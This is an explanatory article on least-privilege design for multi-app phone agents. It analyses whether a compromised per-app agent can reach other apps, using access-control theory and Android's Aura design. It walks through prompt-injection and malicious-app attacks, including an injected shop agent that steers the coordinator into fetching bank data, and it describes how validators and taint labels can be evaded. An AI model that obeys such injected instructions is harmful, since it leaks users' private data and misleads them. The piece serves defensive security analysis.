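# Least privilege for per-app agents on a phone, and whether a compromised app agent stays contained

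## What a multi-app phone agent is and what least privilege asks of it

A phone agent is an AI system that carries out a user's request, such as reordering last week's groceries, by opening apps, reading what they display, and tapping and typing in them. Many requests involve several apps. Developers can have a single agent work through all of them in turn, or have a coordinator split the request into steps and hand each step to an app agent, a sub-agent that works in one app and should have access only to that app.

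Giving each app its own agent applies least privilege, an old rule of computer security that gives each component only the access its job needs. This is meant to keep an attacker who takes over one app's agent from gaining control of the whole phone. How well it works is uncertain, because the app agents still share a coordinator, often share a memory, and have to pass data to one another to complete tasks.

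### How a phone agent operates apps

Many phone agents work from screenshots. In *Imagine to Act* (2026), the model receives at each step the current screenshot, the user's goal and a running summary of the actions so far. It outputs a short line of reasoning, a description of the next action and one machine-readable command. The command can be a tap at a point on a 1000-by-1000 grid, a double-tap, a swipe, text to type, an answer to a question, or a report that the task is complete or infeasible. A program converts the coordinates to the phone's real resolution, performs the action and waits briefly for the screen to settle before the next step. None of these commands refers to a particular app, so the same tap command works on a weather forecast and on a payment button.

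To capture the screen and inject taps, software needs access that ordinary apps lack. *Blind Gods and Broken Screens* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways agents get it. Some use channels built for other purposes, either the Android Debug Bridge, which lets developers control a phone from a computer, or accessibility services, which support screen readers and similar aids. An accessibility service can inspect the text on the screen, click buttons, swipe and press Back on the user's behalf, according to Android's *Create an accessibility service*. Other agents, such as Doubao Mobile Assistant and Honor's YOYO, ship as privileged parts of the phone's system software.

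Google has been closing off Android's accessibility service to phone agents. Google Play's *Use of the AccessibilityService API* prohibits apps from using accessibility access to plan and execute actions autonomously, with an exemption for verified tools for people with disabilities. The clarified rule took effect on 28 January 2026. Google Play's policy preview justifies it on the grounds that such apps can get around Android's privacy controls and act without the user's knowledge. Google is preparing a dedicated framework called Computer Control for assistants that manufacturers preinstall, according to Android's overview for app developers. According to Android's guide to Computer Control, the assistant requests a session for up to six named apps and the system asks the user for permission. The assistant then runs those apps on a virtual display in the background, where it takes screenshots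 and simulates taps, swipes and typing.

An agent can also use structured calls instead of operating the screen. Android's *Overview of AppFunctions* describes Google's version, which is built into Android 16. An app's developer declares functions, such as one that creates a calendar event from a title and a start time. Android indexes them, and an agent looks them up, picks one, fills in the parameters and receives the result. The developer decides which functions exist, which narrows what an agent can do inside the app. This does much less to separate one app from another, because a single privileged permission covers finding and calling other apps' functions. Android grants that permission only to authorised system assistants. In one of Google's examples, the assistant searches the user's email for a noodle recipe and adds the ingredients to a list in a shopping app. If a developer wants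 one sub-agent to reach only the email and another only the shopping list, the assistant itself has to enforce that division.

### Specialised in an app, or restricted to it

A general agent handles a whole task with one model, one history and one set of access rights. *MobileSteward* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) divides the task between a coordinator and a separate agent for each app. The coordinator splits the instruction into single-app tasks and builds a graph that orders them by which tasks need information from others. Each app agent carries out its task and returns a history of screens and actions to the coordinator, which evaluates the result. If the task failed, the coordinator sends back advice for another attempt. Otherwise, it extracts the key information and writes it into the instructions for the tasks that depend on it.

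Liu and colleagues gave each app its own agent to improve accuracy. Single agents lost information and accumulated errors on long tasks, and they struggled with apps that differ widely in layout and function. Security was not among the problems they set out to solve. Each app agent specializes through its prompt, which stresses its proficiency in one app, describes that app, and draws on a memory of tasks that went well there. None of this limits what the agent can access. Its commands are generic: click an element, enter text, swipe, go back, and finish. No command opens another app, but tapping a link or a Share button can bring one to the front, and the agent's next click would then land in that app.

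In the literature, "app agent" can mean a model that is prompted or trained to work in one app, or one that is restricted to that app by separate software, which checks each action and refuses any outside it. Prompts and training shape what the model tends to do, but only an enforced restriction still limits the agent once an attacker controls the model's output. Aura, the design that Zou and colleagues propose, restricts its app agents by running them in sandboxes behind a privileged module.

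### Least privilege, from 1975 to Android

Least privilege got its standard wording in 1975 from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which listed eight design principles for protection mechanisms. Every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main benefit is that an accident or error does less damage. Privileged programs also interact less, so unintended uses of privilege become rarer, and an investigator who suspects misuse has fewer programs to audit. Saltzer and Schroeder compared the rule to the military practice of need-to-know.

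Another of their eight principles, least common mechanism, applies to agents that share a coordinator or a memory. Any mechanism that several users share could carry information between them, so designers should keep shared mechanisms to a minimum and build them with great care. Saltzer and Schroeder offered all eight principles as warnings, not absolute rules. A design that breaks one may still be secure, but it needs careful review at that point.

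Android applies least privilege to apps through its sandbox and its permissions. According to Android's *Application Sandbox*, the system gives each app its own user ID and runs it in its own process, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces the separation. An app that tries to read another app's data, or to dial the phone without permission, fails because its user ID lacks the necessary rights. Permissions give an app access to specific data and functions outside its sandbox. Android's guide to permissions distinguishes install-time permissions, which are granted automatically and mostly carry little risk, from runtime permissions, such as access to contacts or location, which the user must approve in a dialog. Special permissions cover more powerful operations, such as drawing over other apps. Google advises developers to request as few permissions as they can, and to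 request each one only when the user starts the action that needs it.

*The Android Platform Security Model (2023)* gives the reasoning behind this. On a desktop computer, a program traditionally runs with all the rights of the person who started it, so ransomware can encrypt that person's files without breaking any system rule. Android apps, by contrast, are "not considered to be fully authorized agents for user actions". Sharing data between two apps takes four consents. The source app's developer offers a way to share, the user picks the target, the target app accepts the item, and the platform ensures that nothing else is shared. Because no app can act with the user's full rights, nobody can trick the user into letting an app read other apps' data.

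### Why a phone agent falls outside the scheme

An agent that sees the whole screen and can tap anywhere is very close to a program that acts with the user's full rights, which Android's designers ruled out. The sandbox checks which app is requesting data. Suppose an agent reads a balance from a banking screen and types it into a form in another app. The banking app has displayed a page, and the other app has received typed text. Neither has accessed the other's files, so the kernel has no forbidden access to block. *Who Asked for My Data?* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) explains this gap by noting that the platform's protections constrain access that an app initiates under its own identity, while an agent connects what it reads in one app to what it does in another. *ActReal* (2026) similarly argues that agents built into the system widen the boundary the permission model has to protect,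 because they can read screens, launch apps and carry information between them.

Zou and colleagues go further and argue that agents working from the screen "inherently violate the principle of least privilege". To book a ticket, such an agent needs to see the entire display, including any message notification that appears. "Inherently" may be too strong, because Computer Control also works from screenshots, but the operating system limits each session to a list of apps. Still, if a session covers a shop, a calendar and a messaging app, the list does not separate those three from one another. An app can also block screenshots of its sensitive pages, but Zou and colleagues find this too coarse because the agent then cannot use those pages at all.

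User consent also becomes a weaker safeguard, because an agent that can tap anywhere can approve permission requests itself. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) deals with agents that approve requests the task does not need. This happens without an attacker: the app asks for more than it should, and approving the request is the quickest way to continue the task. Android's designers wrote the permission dialog for a person, so it protects rather little when an agent answers it.

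Several authors want to extend the scheme to agents. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) argues for a phone-style permission model for an agent's tools and add-on skills, and describes privilege management in current agents as limited. It also warns that users tire of approving requests and end up granting too much. Google already gives related advice to developers who put a language model inside a single app. Android's *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* recommends exposing only the tools the model needs, preferring tools that do one specific thing, and requiring the user's confirmation for risky actions.

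### How an attacker takes over an app agent

All this access becomes dangerous when someone other than the user can steer the agent. This usually happens through prompt injection, in which text or images the agent reads make it follow an attacker's instructions. Prompt injection works because the model receives the user's request and the contents of the screen in one stream. Zou and colleagues point out that phone agents have no boundary inside that stream, so a sentence from a web page can influence the agent as much as a command from the user. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks on many kinds of agents and traces a large share of them to this failure to separate data from instructions. Security researchers have an older term, "confused deputy", for a component that is tricked into misusing its legitimate access.

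An app agent is compromised when an attacker controls its outputs. This can happen even when the app itself is legitimate. For example, a real shop app displays product reviews and messages from sellers, any of which may contain an injected instruction. The attacker only has to write text where the agent will read it, and doesn't need access to the phone or influence over the shop's developers. The attack works only if the model follows the instruction, and a well-trained model may ignore it.

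A malicious app gives the attacker much more control, because its developer determines everything the agent sees there and how the app responds to each tap. In the technique Wu and colleagues describe, the app first presents a demand for data as part of the user's task and tells the agent which app to open, what to read and where to enter it. It then withholds the result until the agent complies. In their example, a user wants the status of a refund, and the shop app requires "refund account verification", for which the agent has to fetch a card number and balance from the banking app. Most of the shop app's other functions can work normally. Wu and colleagues regard prompt injection as only one possible trigger for this kind of theft, since the demand can look like an ordinary step in the task.

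The attacker may also alter the agent software. Jing and colleagues cover research on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in an agent and that certain interactions later activate. They also cover manipulated tool descriptions, which a model reads before it uses the tool. An attacker could use a malicious add-on skill in the same way. Altered software is a particular concern in designs where each app's developer supplies the app agent, because a dishonest developer could write a dishonest agent without having to persuade a model.

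Some of these routes work more reliably than others, and a planted review may fail many times before it succeeds. To judge containment cautiously, we assume that the attacker fully controls the app agent and chooses every command and word it outputs. Containment then depends on what the rest of the system allows, regardless of how often injections succeed.

### Three tests of containment and a running example

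A compromised app agent stays contained if the answer to each of these questions is no:

1. Can it open another app?
2. Can it obtain another app's data, whether directly or because some other component hands the data over?
3. Can it cause another agent to act against the user's wishes?

The tests are separate because a system can pass one and fail another. For example, an operating system can block every attempt to launch a second app and still be unable to inspect the messages the agents send each other.

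One small task will serve to compare designs and attacks. A user asks the phone to find out when an order will arrive, put the delivery date in the calendar and text it to Ana. The phone holds a shop app, a calendar, a messaging app and a banking app, and each has its own app agent. The task does not need the banking app. Under a strict reading of least privilege, the access would look like this:

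| Component | Job in this task | Access the job needs |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Plan the steps and pass the date along | The user's request and the app agents' replies |
| Shop agent | Find the delivery date | The order page in the shop app |
| Calendar agent | Add one event | Creating an event in the calendar |
| Messaging agent | Send one text | The conversation with Ana |
| Banking agent | None | None |

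Limiting each agent to one app allows more than this table does. The shop agent could also place an order or change the delivery address, which the task doesn't require. Dividing access by app therefore only approximates Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of giving the least access needed for the job.

Now suppose an attacker controls the shop agent, through a planted seller message, a dishonest shop app or altered agent software. Suppose also that the operating system blocks every tap the agent attempts outside the shop app. The coordinator still needs a delivery date from the shop agent, so it will read whatever text the attacker sends before it writes instructions for the calendar and messaging agents.

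## What access-control theory predicts about a compromised app agent

Most of the computer security theory relevant to a compromised app agent is decades older than language models. It covers programs that take input from other programs that lack their access, and programs that leak the data their callers give them. The original texts concern compilers, time-sharing systems and ordinary apps, but their reasoning also applies to app agents because it depends only on what each program may access and what programs send to each other.

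### The coordinator as a confused deputy

The confused deputy got its name from an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold computing time on shared machines. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler that the staff had allowed to write to any file in its own directory so that it could store usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and Tymshare lost its billing information.

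Hardy traces the accident to the compiler's two sources of authority, its own licence and the rights of whoever ran it. When the compiler opened a file, it could not specify which authority to use. Checking for forbidden file names would not have solved this, because some users might have good reason to write to that directory, and the compiler would have needed changing for every new sensitive file. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy prefers to use capabilities, which are references that both identify an object and authorise its use. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and someone who cannot write to the billing file would have no such capability to pass.

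A coordinator is in a similar position. It uses the user's authority while acting on both the user's request and the shop agent's text, and its model cannot reliably distinguish the two. Capabilities would solve part of the problem. The user's request names Ana, so the system can give the messaging agent a reference to Ana's conversation alone, and nothing the shop agent writes can change the recipient. However, the reference does not restrict what the messaging agent sends to Ana.

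### The same problem between Android apps

Phones had confused deputies well before phone agents existed. In *Permission Re-Delegation* (2011), Felt, Wang and colleagues studied Android apps that hold a permission and perform a privileged task for an app without it. Of 872 apps, 320 were at risk because they held permissions and exposed an interface that other apps could call. The researchers built working attacks on five of the 16 preinstalled system apps, using 15 vulnerabilities. For example, any app could switch Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or GPS tracking on and off by sending the Settings app the message it expected from its own buttons. In *FReD* (2022), Gorski, Thorn and colleagues still found 12 confused deputies that third-party apps could reach on three devices running Android 10.

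Felt and colleagues also built a defence. When a requesting app R sends a message to a deputy D, the operating system cuts D's permissions down to those that both apps hold:

P(D) becomes P(D) ∩ P(R)

An app without permission to send texts can then no longer get another app to send one for it. The rule applies at each step in a chain, so a request that passes through three apps keeps only the permissions all three share. This stopped every attack the researchers had found on Android's system apps.

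However, the defence does not apply to replies. If a privileged app requests a value from an unprivileged app and receives a malicious reply, it keeps all its permissions while acting on that reply. Felt and colleagues accepted this gap because closing it would break ordinary apps. One of their examples, Beer Cloud, uses a barcode scanner app to identify a beer, then sends the result and the user's location to its server to find nearby bars. The scanner has no location permission, so cutting Beer Cloud's permissions to match the scanner's after the reply would stop Beer Cloud from working.

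The delivery date reaches the coordinator as a reply, too. If the rule covered replies, the coordinator would keep only the rights it shares with the shop agent and could no longer have the date added to the calendar. To complete the task, the system has to let the shop agent's answer influence what happens in other apps, but a designer can choose how much influence to allow.

### Permission, authority and reach

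Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* (2003) provides two terms for measuring that influence. Permission is what a program may do directly, and authority is everything it can bring about, including through other programs. In their example, Alice may read a password file and Bob may not, but Alice sends Bob copies of the text, which gives him the authority to read the file without the permission. Miller and Shapiro find it unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's principle calls for the least permission or the least authority, and they consider the difference enormous. One of the three tests of containment, whether the shop agent can open another app, concerns its permission. The other two concern its authority, since they test whether it can get data through another component or make another agent act.

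An access matrix records permissions, with a row for each component and a column for each resource. For the running example, with each agent limited to one app, it looks like this:

| | Shop app | Calendar | Messages | Banking app | Can send text to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop agent | Read, act | – | – | – | Coordinator |
| Calendar agent | – | Read, act | – | – | Coordinator |
| Messaging agent | – | – | Read, act | – | Coordinator |
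| Banking agent | – | – | – | Read, act | Coordinator |
| Coordinator | – | – | – | – | All four agents |

In the app columns, the separation is perfect. To find the shop agent's authority, draw an arrow from one component to another wherever the output of one can influence what the other does. The last column gives eight arrows, one from each app agent to the coordinator and one back. Then follow the arrows from the shop agent:

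- After one step: the coordinator.
- After two steps: the calendar agent, the messaging agent and the banking agent.

Each of these agents can act in its own app, so the shop agent could influence all four apps even though it has permission for only one. Adding more apps does not help, because each new app agent would also be two steps away from it.

Such a calculation uses only the arrangement of permissions and assumes that every component might pass on anything it receives. Miller and Shapiro point out that the result is either a reliable "no" or a "maybe". The banking app is a "maybe" here, and removing an arrow can change that to a "no". For example, if the system never starts the banking agent for a delivery question, the shop agent cannot use it to reach the bank.

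Knowing how a component behaves can also tighten the estimate. A reviewer can read an ordinary program's code and establish that it only forwards dates. Nobody can yet do this for a language model, so a coordinator that is just a model and its prompt gets only the loose estimate, however well it behaves in practice. A firmer guarantee has to come from conventional software around the model.

Recent surveys of agent security describe the same gap. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 197 works on multi-agent systems and calls one recurring failure "transitive authorization failure". Each handoff looks valid to the agent that receives it, but information about where the instruction came from, or what it was meant to cover, gets lost along the way. Jing and colleagues want agents to treat each other's messages as bounded contributions, not as control signals.

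### Three coordinators compared

Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Agent*, describe agent designs by what the acting model gets to see. Let T be trusted material such as the user's request, U untrusted material such as the shop agent's reply, and I the history so far. An undefended agent chooses its action from all three:

A = π(T, U, I)

A coordinator that accepts free text from its app agents works this way. Suppose a compromised shop agent replies that delivery is on hold until the buyer confirms the last payment, and that the coordinator should get the amount from the banking agent. If the coordinator complies, its next message to the shop agent contains data from the bank. No permission check fails, because every agent stayed inside its own app. The access matrix does not affect whether the coordinator complies. A good model may well refuse, and later sections report how often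 models did in experiments.

A coordinator can instead accept only a restricted value, Ũ:

A = π(T, Ũ, I)

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) allows four kinds of value to pass from a model that reads untrusted text to one that acts: whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes/no values and choices from a fixed list. In the paper's calendar example, a model reads another person's emails and returns proposed meeting times from a list of fixed slots. If the delivery task used this design, conventional software would check that the shop agent's answer is a date and discard anything else, so the coordinator would never see a sentence written by the attacker. The coordinator could still choose its next step based on the date, so the shop agent could trigger anything the coordinator would do in response to some date, such as cancelling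 an order that seems very late.

The remaining option is to write the plan before reading any result:

P = π(T, ∅, ∅)

For the delivery task, the plan could be a short program:

```
d = shop_agent.delivery_date()
calendar_agent.add_event("Delivery", d)
messaging_agent.send(to="Ana", text="Arrives on " + d)
```

The shop agent's reply cannot add a step, start the banking agent or change the recipient. Because the plan is written out, software can also inspect it before it runs. *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (1977) presented such an inspection for ordinary programs. It can prove that results meant to be non-confidential do not depend on confidential input. If a coordinator decides each step as it goes, there is no complete plan to inspect.

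A fixed plan does not restrict what `d` contains. If `d` can be any text, the shop agent writes part of the message to Ana and could include a fraudulent payment link. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a plan that reads a calendar and then emails John, where an injection in the calendar can still alter the email. The messaging agent is also a language model, and it reads `d` before acting. Because it has permission to use the whole messaging app, an instruction hidden in `d` could cause it to text other people. The fixed plan protects the coordinator but does not prevent this. Accepting only a date for `d` would block both the fraudulent link and the hidden instruction.

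| Coordinator | Who chooses the steps | What the shop agent can do to the calendar and messages | Banking app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards free text | Coordinator, influenced by the shop agent | Possibly anything their agents can do | Possibly within reach |
| Accepts only a date, then decides | Coordinator, influenced by the date | Insert a false date, or trigger whatever a date can trigger | Within reach only if some date would lead there |
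| Fixed plan, any text as the result | Plan | Insert any text, and possibly steer the agents that read it | Out of reach |
| Fixed plan, only a date as the result | Plan | Insert a false date | Out of reach |

### How much fits in a date

A field that can take N different values carries at most log₂ N bits each time someone fills it in. If the coordinator accepts any of the next 60 days, a date field carries at most log₂ 60, or about 5.9 bits. A message of 100 keyboard characters can carry about 657 bits, since each character is one of 95. Jacob and colleagues tested their calendar design with one-hour slots between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. over a week, which gives 63 slots, or just under 6 bits for each proposed time.

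The limit applies to each answer separately, so if the coordinator asks again whenever a date seems odd, ten answers can carry up to 59 bits. Jacob and colleagues keep lists short so that an attacker cannot spell out a hidden message over many entries. A field's type alone does not limit its capacity, because a whole number with no upper bound can encode a text of any length. A model would have to decode that text before it could do any harm.

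Hu and colleagues argue more broadly that a length limit could block attacks and still let the task succeed, because attacks on the strongest models tend to require long injections, while an agent often needs only a little information to choose its next useful action. This rests on an empirical assumption about how models behave. In their own test, on a coding agent restricted to 100-character hints, an attack designed around the defence still worked in 11 of 232 runs. A 60-day date field is a firmer barrier because it has no room for an instruction in words.

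However, capacity is a poor measure of harm, because the possible damage depends on what the rest of the system does with a value it receives. A ten-digit account number carries only about 33 bits, but a false one is enough to send a payment to a thief. A single false yes/no answer to "has the seller issued the refund?" could lead the user to drop a valid claim.

A false date also passes every check described so far. Suppose the parcel is due on 18 December and the compromised shop agent reports the 21st. Both are valid dates within the next 60 days, so the software accepts either. The calendar agent then creates the wrong event and the messaging agent misinforms Ana, although both follow their instructions correctly. Jacob and colleagues exclude such misleading inputs from the attacks they defend against, because the inputs leave the agent's task unchanged. That exclusion is reasonable for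 a defence against prompt injection, but the shop agent still fails the third test of containment, because it has caused two other agents to do something the user did not want.

The system needs another source to catch the lie. In Jacob and colleagues' shopping example, one model scores each product review from 0 to 10 for support and relevance, and the purchasing agent sees the medians, so a single dishonest review among many changes little. The delivery date, however, comes from only one agent. A courier's email in another app could confirm it, but someone would have to give an agent access to that email, so the task would need more access.

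### What the shop agent can learn

So far the concern has been integrity, meaning whether an attacker can change what other agents do, but secrecy is a separate concern. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives data to a service, which is someone else's program. Even if the service can access nothing else, it can harm the customer by not performing as advertised or by leaking the data to the service's owner. Lampson sees no general technical solution to wrong results short of certifying the program, but they at least leave the customer with evidence, while a leak usually leaves no sign. He calls preventing leaks the confinement problem.

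His simplest solution is a program that keeps no data between calls and never calls another program. He considers this impractical, so he relaxes it. A confined program may call other programs if they are either trusted or confined as well. A shop agent cannot meet even the relaxed rule. It has to operate an app that communicates with the shop's servers, and it can type any information it has into a search box or a message to a seller. So the shop, and any attacker who controls the agent, can learn everything the coordinator sends it. If the coordinator forwards the user's whole request, the shop agent receives Ana's name. If the coordinator adds that the user needs the parcel before leaving for Lisbon on Friday, an attacker learns when the home will be empty. Limiting the agent to one app does not prevent this. The coordinator has to limit what it sends, and for this task an order number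 is enough.

Less obvious channels remain. Lampson notes that a service can hide data in the bill it issues, and that a strict format for bills reduces this to a few bits or tens of bits. The date field can leak data in a similar way. A service can also signal through its timing or its load on the machine, which he calls covert channels. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that ordinary channels can be closed with little overhead, but that closing covert ones seems to impose an unreasonable performance penalty. On a phone, these channels matter mainly for an agent that holds something secret. For example, a compromised banking agent could signal through how long it takes to answer.

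In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), Denning turned such reasoning into rules a system can check. She observed that most access controls govern immediate access to an object but not where the information can flow afterwards. In her model, every piece of data belongs to a security class, and a relation, written →, defines which classes may flow into which. If a program combines data from classes A and B, the result belongs to a class written A ⊕ B, which is at least as restricted as either. The flow relation is transitive, so if A may flow to B and B to C, then A may flow to C. With a few more assumptions, the classes form a lattice, with one least restricted class at the bottom and one most restricted class at the top.

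On a phone, the class of a piece of data can be the set of apps it came from. A note that combines the delivery date with the user's appointments then has the class {shop, calendar}, and may go only to places cleared for both. Suppose a coordinator has read replies from all four app agents. Because a model might draw on anything in its context, each sentence it writes has the class {shop, calendar, messages, banking}, the top of the lattice. Data may not flow to a lower class, so under a strict reading the coordinator can no longer send even an order number to the shop agent. Felt and colleagues rejected taint tracking, which marks data and follows it through a program, partly because the marks would spread until the system became too restrictive. A workable design has to label individual values and keep most of them out of the coordinator's context. A later section covers systems that attempt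 this.

Denning also showed that information can flow without anyone copying it. If b starts nonzero, anyone who sees b after the instruction "if a = 0 then b := 0" knows whether a was zero, even if the assignment never ran. A coordinator can leak in the same way if it checks each delivery date against the user's calendar and asks the shop agent for another whenever there is a clash. Its requests contain no calendar data, but a compromised shop agent can propose sixty dates in turn and learn from the responses which days in a two-month period the user is busy.

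Secrecy and integrity therefore need separate labels. The delivery date is hardly secret and could go to any app, but it is untrusted, so it should not determine what the agents do. The bank balance is reliable but private. A system with a single "sensitive" label would handle one of them wrongly.

### When containment follows, and when it cannot

For the delivery task, the theory supports a firm prediction of containment if five conditions hold:

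1. Software outside the models confines each agent to its app, and the agents share no clipboard, file or memory that bypasses the coordinator.
2. The user's request alone determines which agents act, in what order, and on which conversation or account.
3. Every value from the shop agent comes from a small fixed set, and the user can live with any of those values being false.
4. The shop agent receives only what the user would willingly tell the shop, and no later request to it depends on data from another app.
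5. The operating system and the software that checks the values work correctly.

The shop agent then cannot open another app or obtain another app's data, except what might leak through timing. It can influence the other agents only through the date it supplies, which may be false. A system that does not meet these conditions may still resist most attacks because its models often refuse injected instructions, but containment then depends on the models' behaviour.

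The ban on shared storage is hard to enforce because apps themselves store text. In the calendar design of Jacob and colleagues, the acting model never reads a meeting's description, but the system copies it into the calendar event. A calendar agent that later opens the event will read whatever the other person wrote. The date-only design avoids this because it stores none of the shop agent's words.

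Some requests cannot satisfy the conditions. If the user says "do what Ana's message asks", the steps depend on the message, so the coordinator cannot write the plan before an agent has read it. Hu and colleagues identify this as the general weakness of planning first, because the plan cannot use what the agent discovers along the way unless the system allows some feedback. Strict separation fails too, because the coordinator has to understand the message to act on it. If Ana's message asks for the user's bank balance, the user's instruction has authorised the request. The access rules cannot distinguish a message that Ana wrote from one that a compromised messaging agent made up.

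A fixed menu helps with part of this. The developer could let Ana's message select one of three actions, which are sending her the delivery date, adding an event and asking the user. The messaging agent's answer then carries at most log₂ 3 bits (about 1.6), plus the details of the event. Any other request from Ana goes back to the user.

Other everyday requests fail different conditions. "Text Ana a summary of what the seller wrote" requires free text from the shop app to reach another person, so a false or malicious summary can get through even if every step and the recipient are fixed. "Ask the seller to deliver when I'm free" requires the shop agent to learn something about the calendar. The user may accept either, but the system can then at best limit the shop agent to the influence or disclosure that the request requires.

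## Phone designs that confine each agent to one app or one task

The most detailed design for a phone with one agent per app is Aura, which Zou and colleagues proposed in February 2026. Conventional software in Aura enforces much of what access-control theory requires, but the rest of its defence depends on a language model or the user noticing that something is wrong. Confining each agent to an app also leaves it with far more access than most tasks need, so other researchers propose granting access for one task at a time.

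### Coordinator, app agents and Agent Kernel

Aura's coordinator, which Zou and colleagues call the System Agent, holds system privileges but cannot operate third-party apps itself. Agents supplied by the apps' developers do that. They run in separate sandboxes and are supposed to receive only the details their step requires. In the delivery task, the shop agent would get an order number but no information about Ana.

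Some app agents are plain tools without a language model, such as a calculator or a booking function. Others reason through several steps, as an agent for a bank or a social network might. An injected instruction cannot take over a plain tool because the tool has no language model that could follow it, but a dishonest developer can still program the tool to return false results.

Every message between the coordinator and an app agent passes through the Agent Kernel, a privileged module of the operating system. The module also intercepts the agents' calls to Android's sensitive functions. The phone verifies the module's code at start-up and offers no agent functions if the check fails.

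Aura's agents call structured functions instead of reading the screen, which prevents some leaks. For example, a booking agent without access to notifications cannot see a private message that arrives while it works. An agent that taps is also harder to confine, because a tap lands in whichever app is in front when the phone executes it, as Qian, Qian and colleagues (2026) show in *Mind the Gap*. But Aura's approach requires every developer to supply an interface. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that large platforms such as WeChat and Taobao resist agents that bypass their screens, and hope that developers will cooperate once apps compete to fulfil users' requests.

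### Identity cards and permission ceilings

Each agent in Aura carries a signed identity card from a central registry, which phone makers and operating-system vendors would run. Zou and colleagues define the card as

C = Sign(ID ∥ K ∥ S_max)

The ID stands for a combination of developer, app code and user account. K is the agent's public key, and the matching private key stays in a protected area of the phone's hardware. S_max lists every permission and every network domain the agent may ever request. The symbol ∥ joins the three items, and the registry signs them together, so changing any of them invalidates the card. The developer proposes S_max, and the registry can refuse it, for instance if a calculator app requests camera access.

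While a task runs, the coordinator's model works out which permissions the current step needs. Zou and colleagues call this set P_req. Before granting access to a sensitive function, the Agent Kernel checks that

P_req ⊆ S_max

A calculator that requests the user's contacts fails this test immediately. If a request is within the ceiling, S_max, but the agent doesn't yet have the permission, the system asks the user. An attacker's wording cannot enlarge S_max, but P_req is a weaker limit because a model chooses it.

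The ceiling also has to cover everything the app agent will ever do. A shop agent that sometimes places orders needs access to payment and the delivery address, so both stay in its S_max even when the user only wants to know a date. The coordinator also has a ceiling, but it cannot exclude much because the coordinator must be able to call every app agent.

Session tokens prevent impersonation. The coordinator presents its card when it starts and receives a token tied to its running process. When it calls an app agent, it shows this token, and the Agent Kernel verifies the app agent's card and issues that agent a token. For every later request, the Agent Kernel looks up the caller's process number and user ID in the operating system's records, so another process can't use a copied token. Each token expires when its process ends.

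A compromised shop agent therefore cannot pose as the banking agent or the coordinator, but it can still give the coordinator a false answer under its own name. The signature that Aura requires on each result doesn't prevent this, because it proves only that the shop agent sent the date, not that the date is correct.

### Checks on each sensitive action

An agent can affect the phone only by calling Android's functions, and Aura intercepts the dangerous calls. Zou and colleagues list five groups of these: payments and premium texts, changes to stored data, access to private information such as contacts and location, changes to the system such as installing an app, and sending data over the network. Aura holds each intercepted call until it passes the checks.

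The Agent Kernel compares the destination of each network request with the domains in the agent's S_max. It drops any request to an unlisted server and alerts the user. This would stop a legitimate shop agent from following an injected instruction to send the user's address to an attacker's website.

The list of allowed servers would not stop a malicious developer, because the developer writes it. A shop app has to contact the shop's server, so the developer can declare their own server and every request to it will pass. The registry could reject the developer at enrolment, but a shop app that declares a shop server looks normal. Scanning the app may not help either. Wu and colleagues ran 83 of their data-stealing apps through commercial and open scanners, which flagged none of them. The registry can revoke the developer's card once someone discovers the theft, but by then the data has already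 been taken.

Even if the developer is honest, the list controls only which server receives the data. If the attacker is a seller on the platform, an injected shop agent can send them the data as an ordinary customer message through the shop's own listed domain.

Aura also labels data by origin. User input and the coordinator's own state count as verified, while web content, material from third-party apps and the clipboard count as tainted. The label stays with the data in short-term and long-term memory, and anything an agent derives from tainted data is also tainted. Before a tainted value fills a parameter of a sensitive call, the system stops and shows the user a confirmation card. Only the user's physical approval removes the label.

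Applying this strict rule means deciding which of a model's outputs derive from which inputs. By Denning's reasoning, everything the coordinator writes after reading the shop agent's reply would be tainted. In *AgentKernel*, a follow-up that extends the design to agents on other computers, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a finer method. Their system divides a conversation into segments of known origin, works out which segments support each remembered item, and gives the item the least restrictive label those segments allow. They concede that an attacker can write text that blurs the segments, so that an item gets a less restrictive label than it should. Labelling the whole conversation would avoid such errors but would make most of the agent's memory unusable. *AOHP* (2026), an open-source fork of Android, also tracks sensitive data across system boundaries.

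Calls that pass the taint rule go to Zou and colleagues' Runtime Alignment Validator, a language model that receives the user's request, the task history and the proposed action. It lets the action through or asks the user to confirm it. If the history includes the shop agent's replies, the attacker's text reaches this model too.

An optional faster mode weakens the check further. After one operation of a given type passes the check, later operations of that type in the same session run immediately while the validator examines them in the background. If the validator finds a mistake, the system withdraws the privilege and warns the user, but by then a text message has already reached its recipient.

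### The delivery task with a compromised shop agent

Suppose the shop agent again claims that the parcel is on hold and that the coordinator must get the amount of the last payment from the banking agent. The Agent Kernel finds a valid signature, wraps the reply in tags that mark it as an app agent's observation, and passes it to the coordinator. The coordinator's standing instructions are to treat anything inside such tags as passive data, "devoid of executable authority".

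Zou and colleagues describe this filtering as "deterministic, OS-enforced mediation", but only the tagging is deterministic. The software adds the tags every time, while the coordinator's model may not follow the instruction about them. The coordinator is also supposed to compare each new step with the original request, but that check depends on the same model that the attacker has just misled.

If the coordinator calls the banking agent, that agent passes the fixed checks because it has a valid card, stays within its S_max and contacts the bank's own server. The validator should then flag that a delivery question does not require a payment amount, although "confirm the payment so that the parcel can ship" is a plausible reason to include one.

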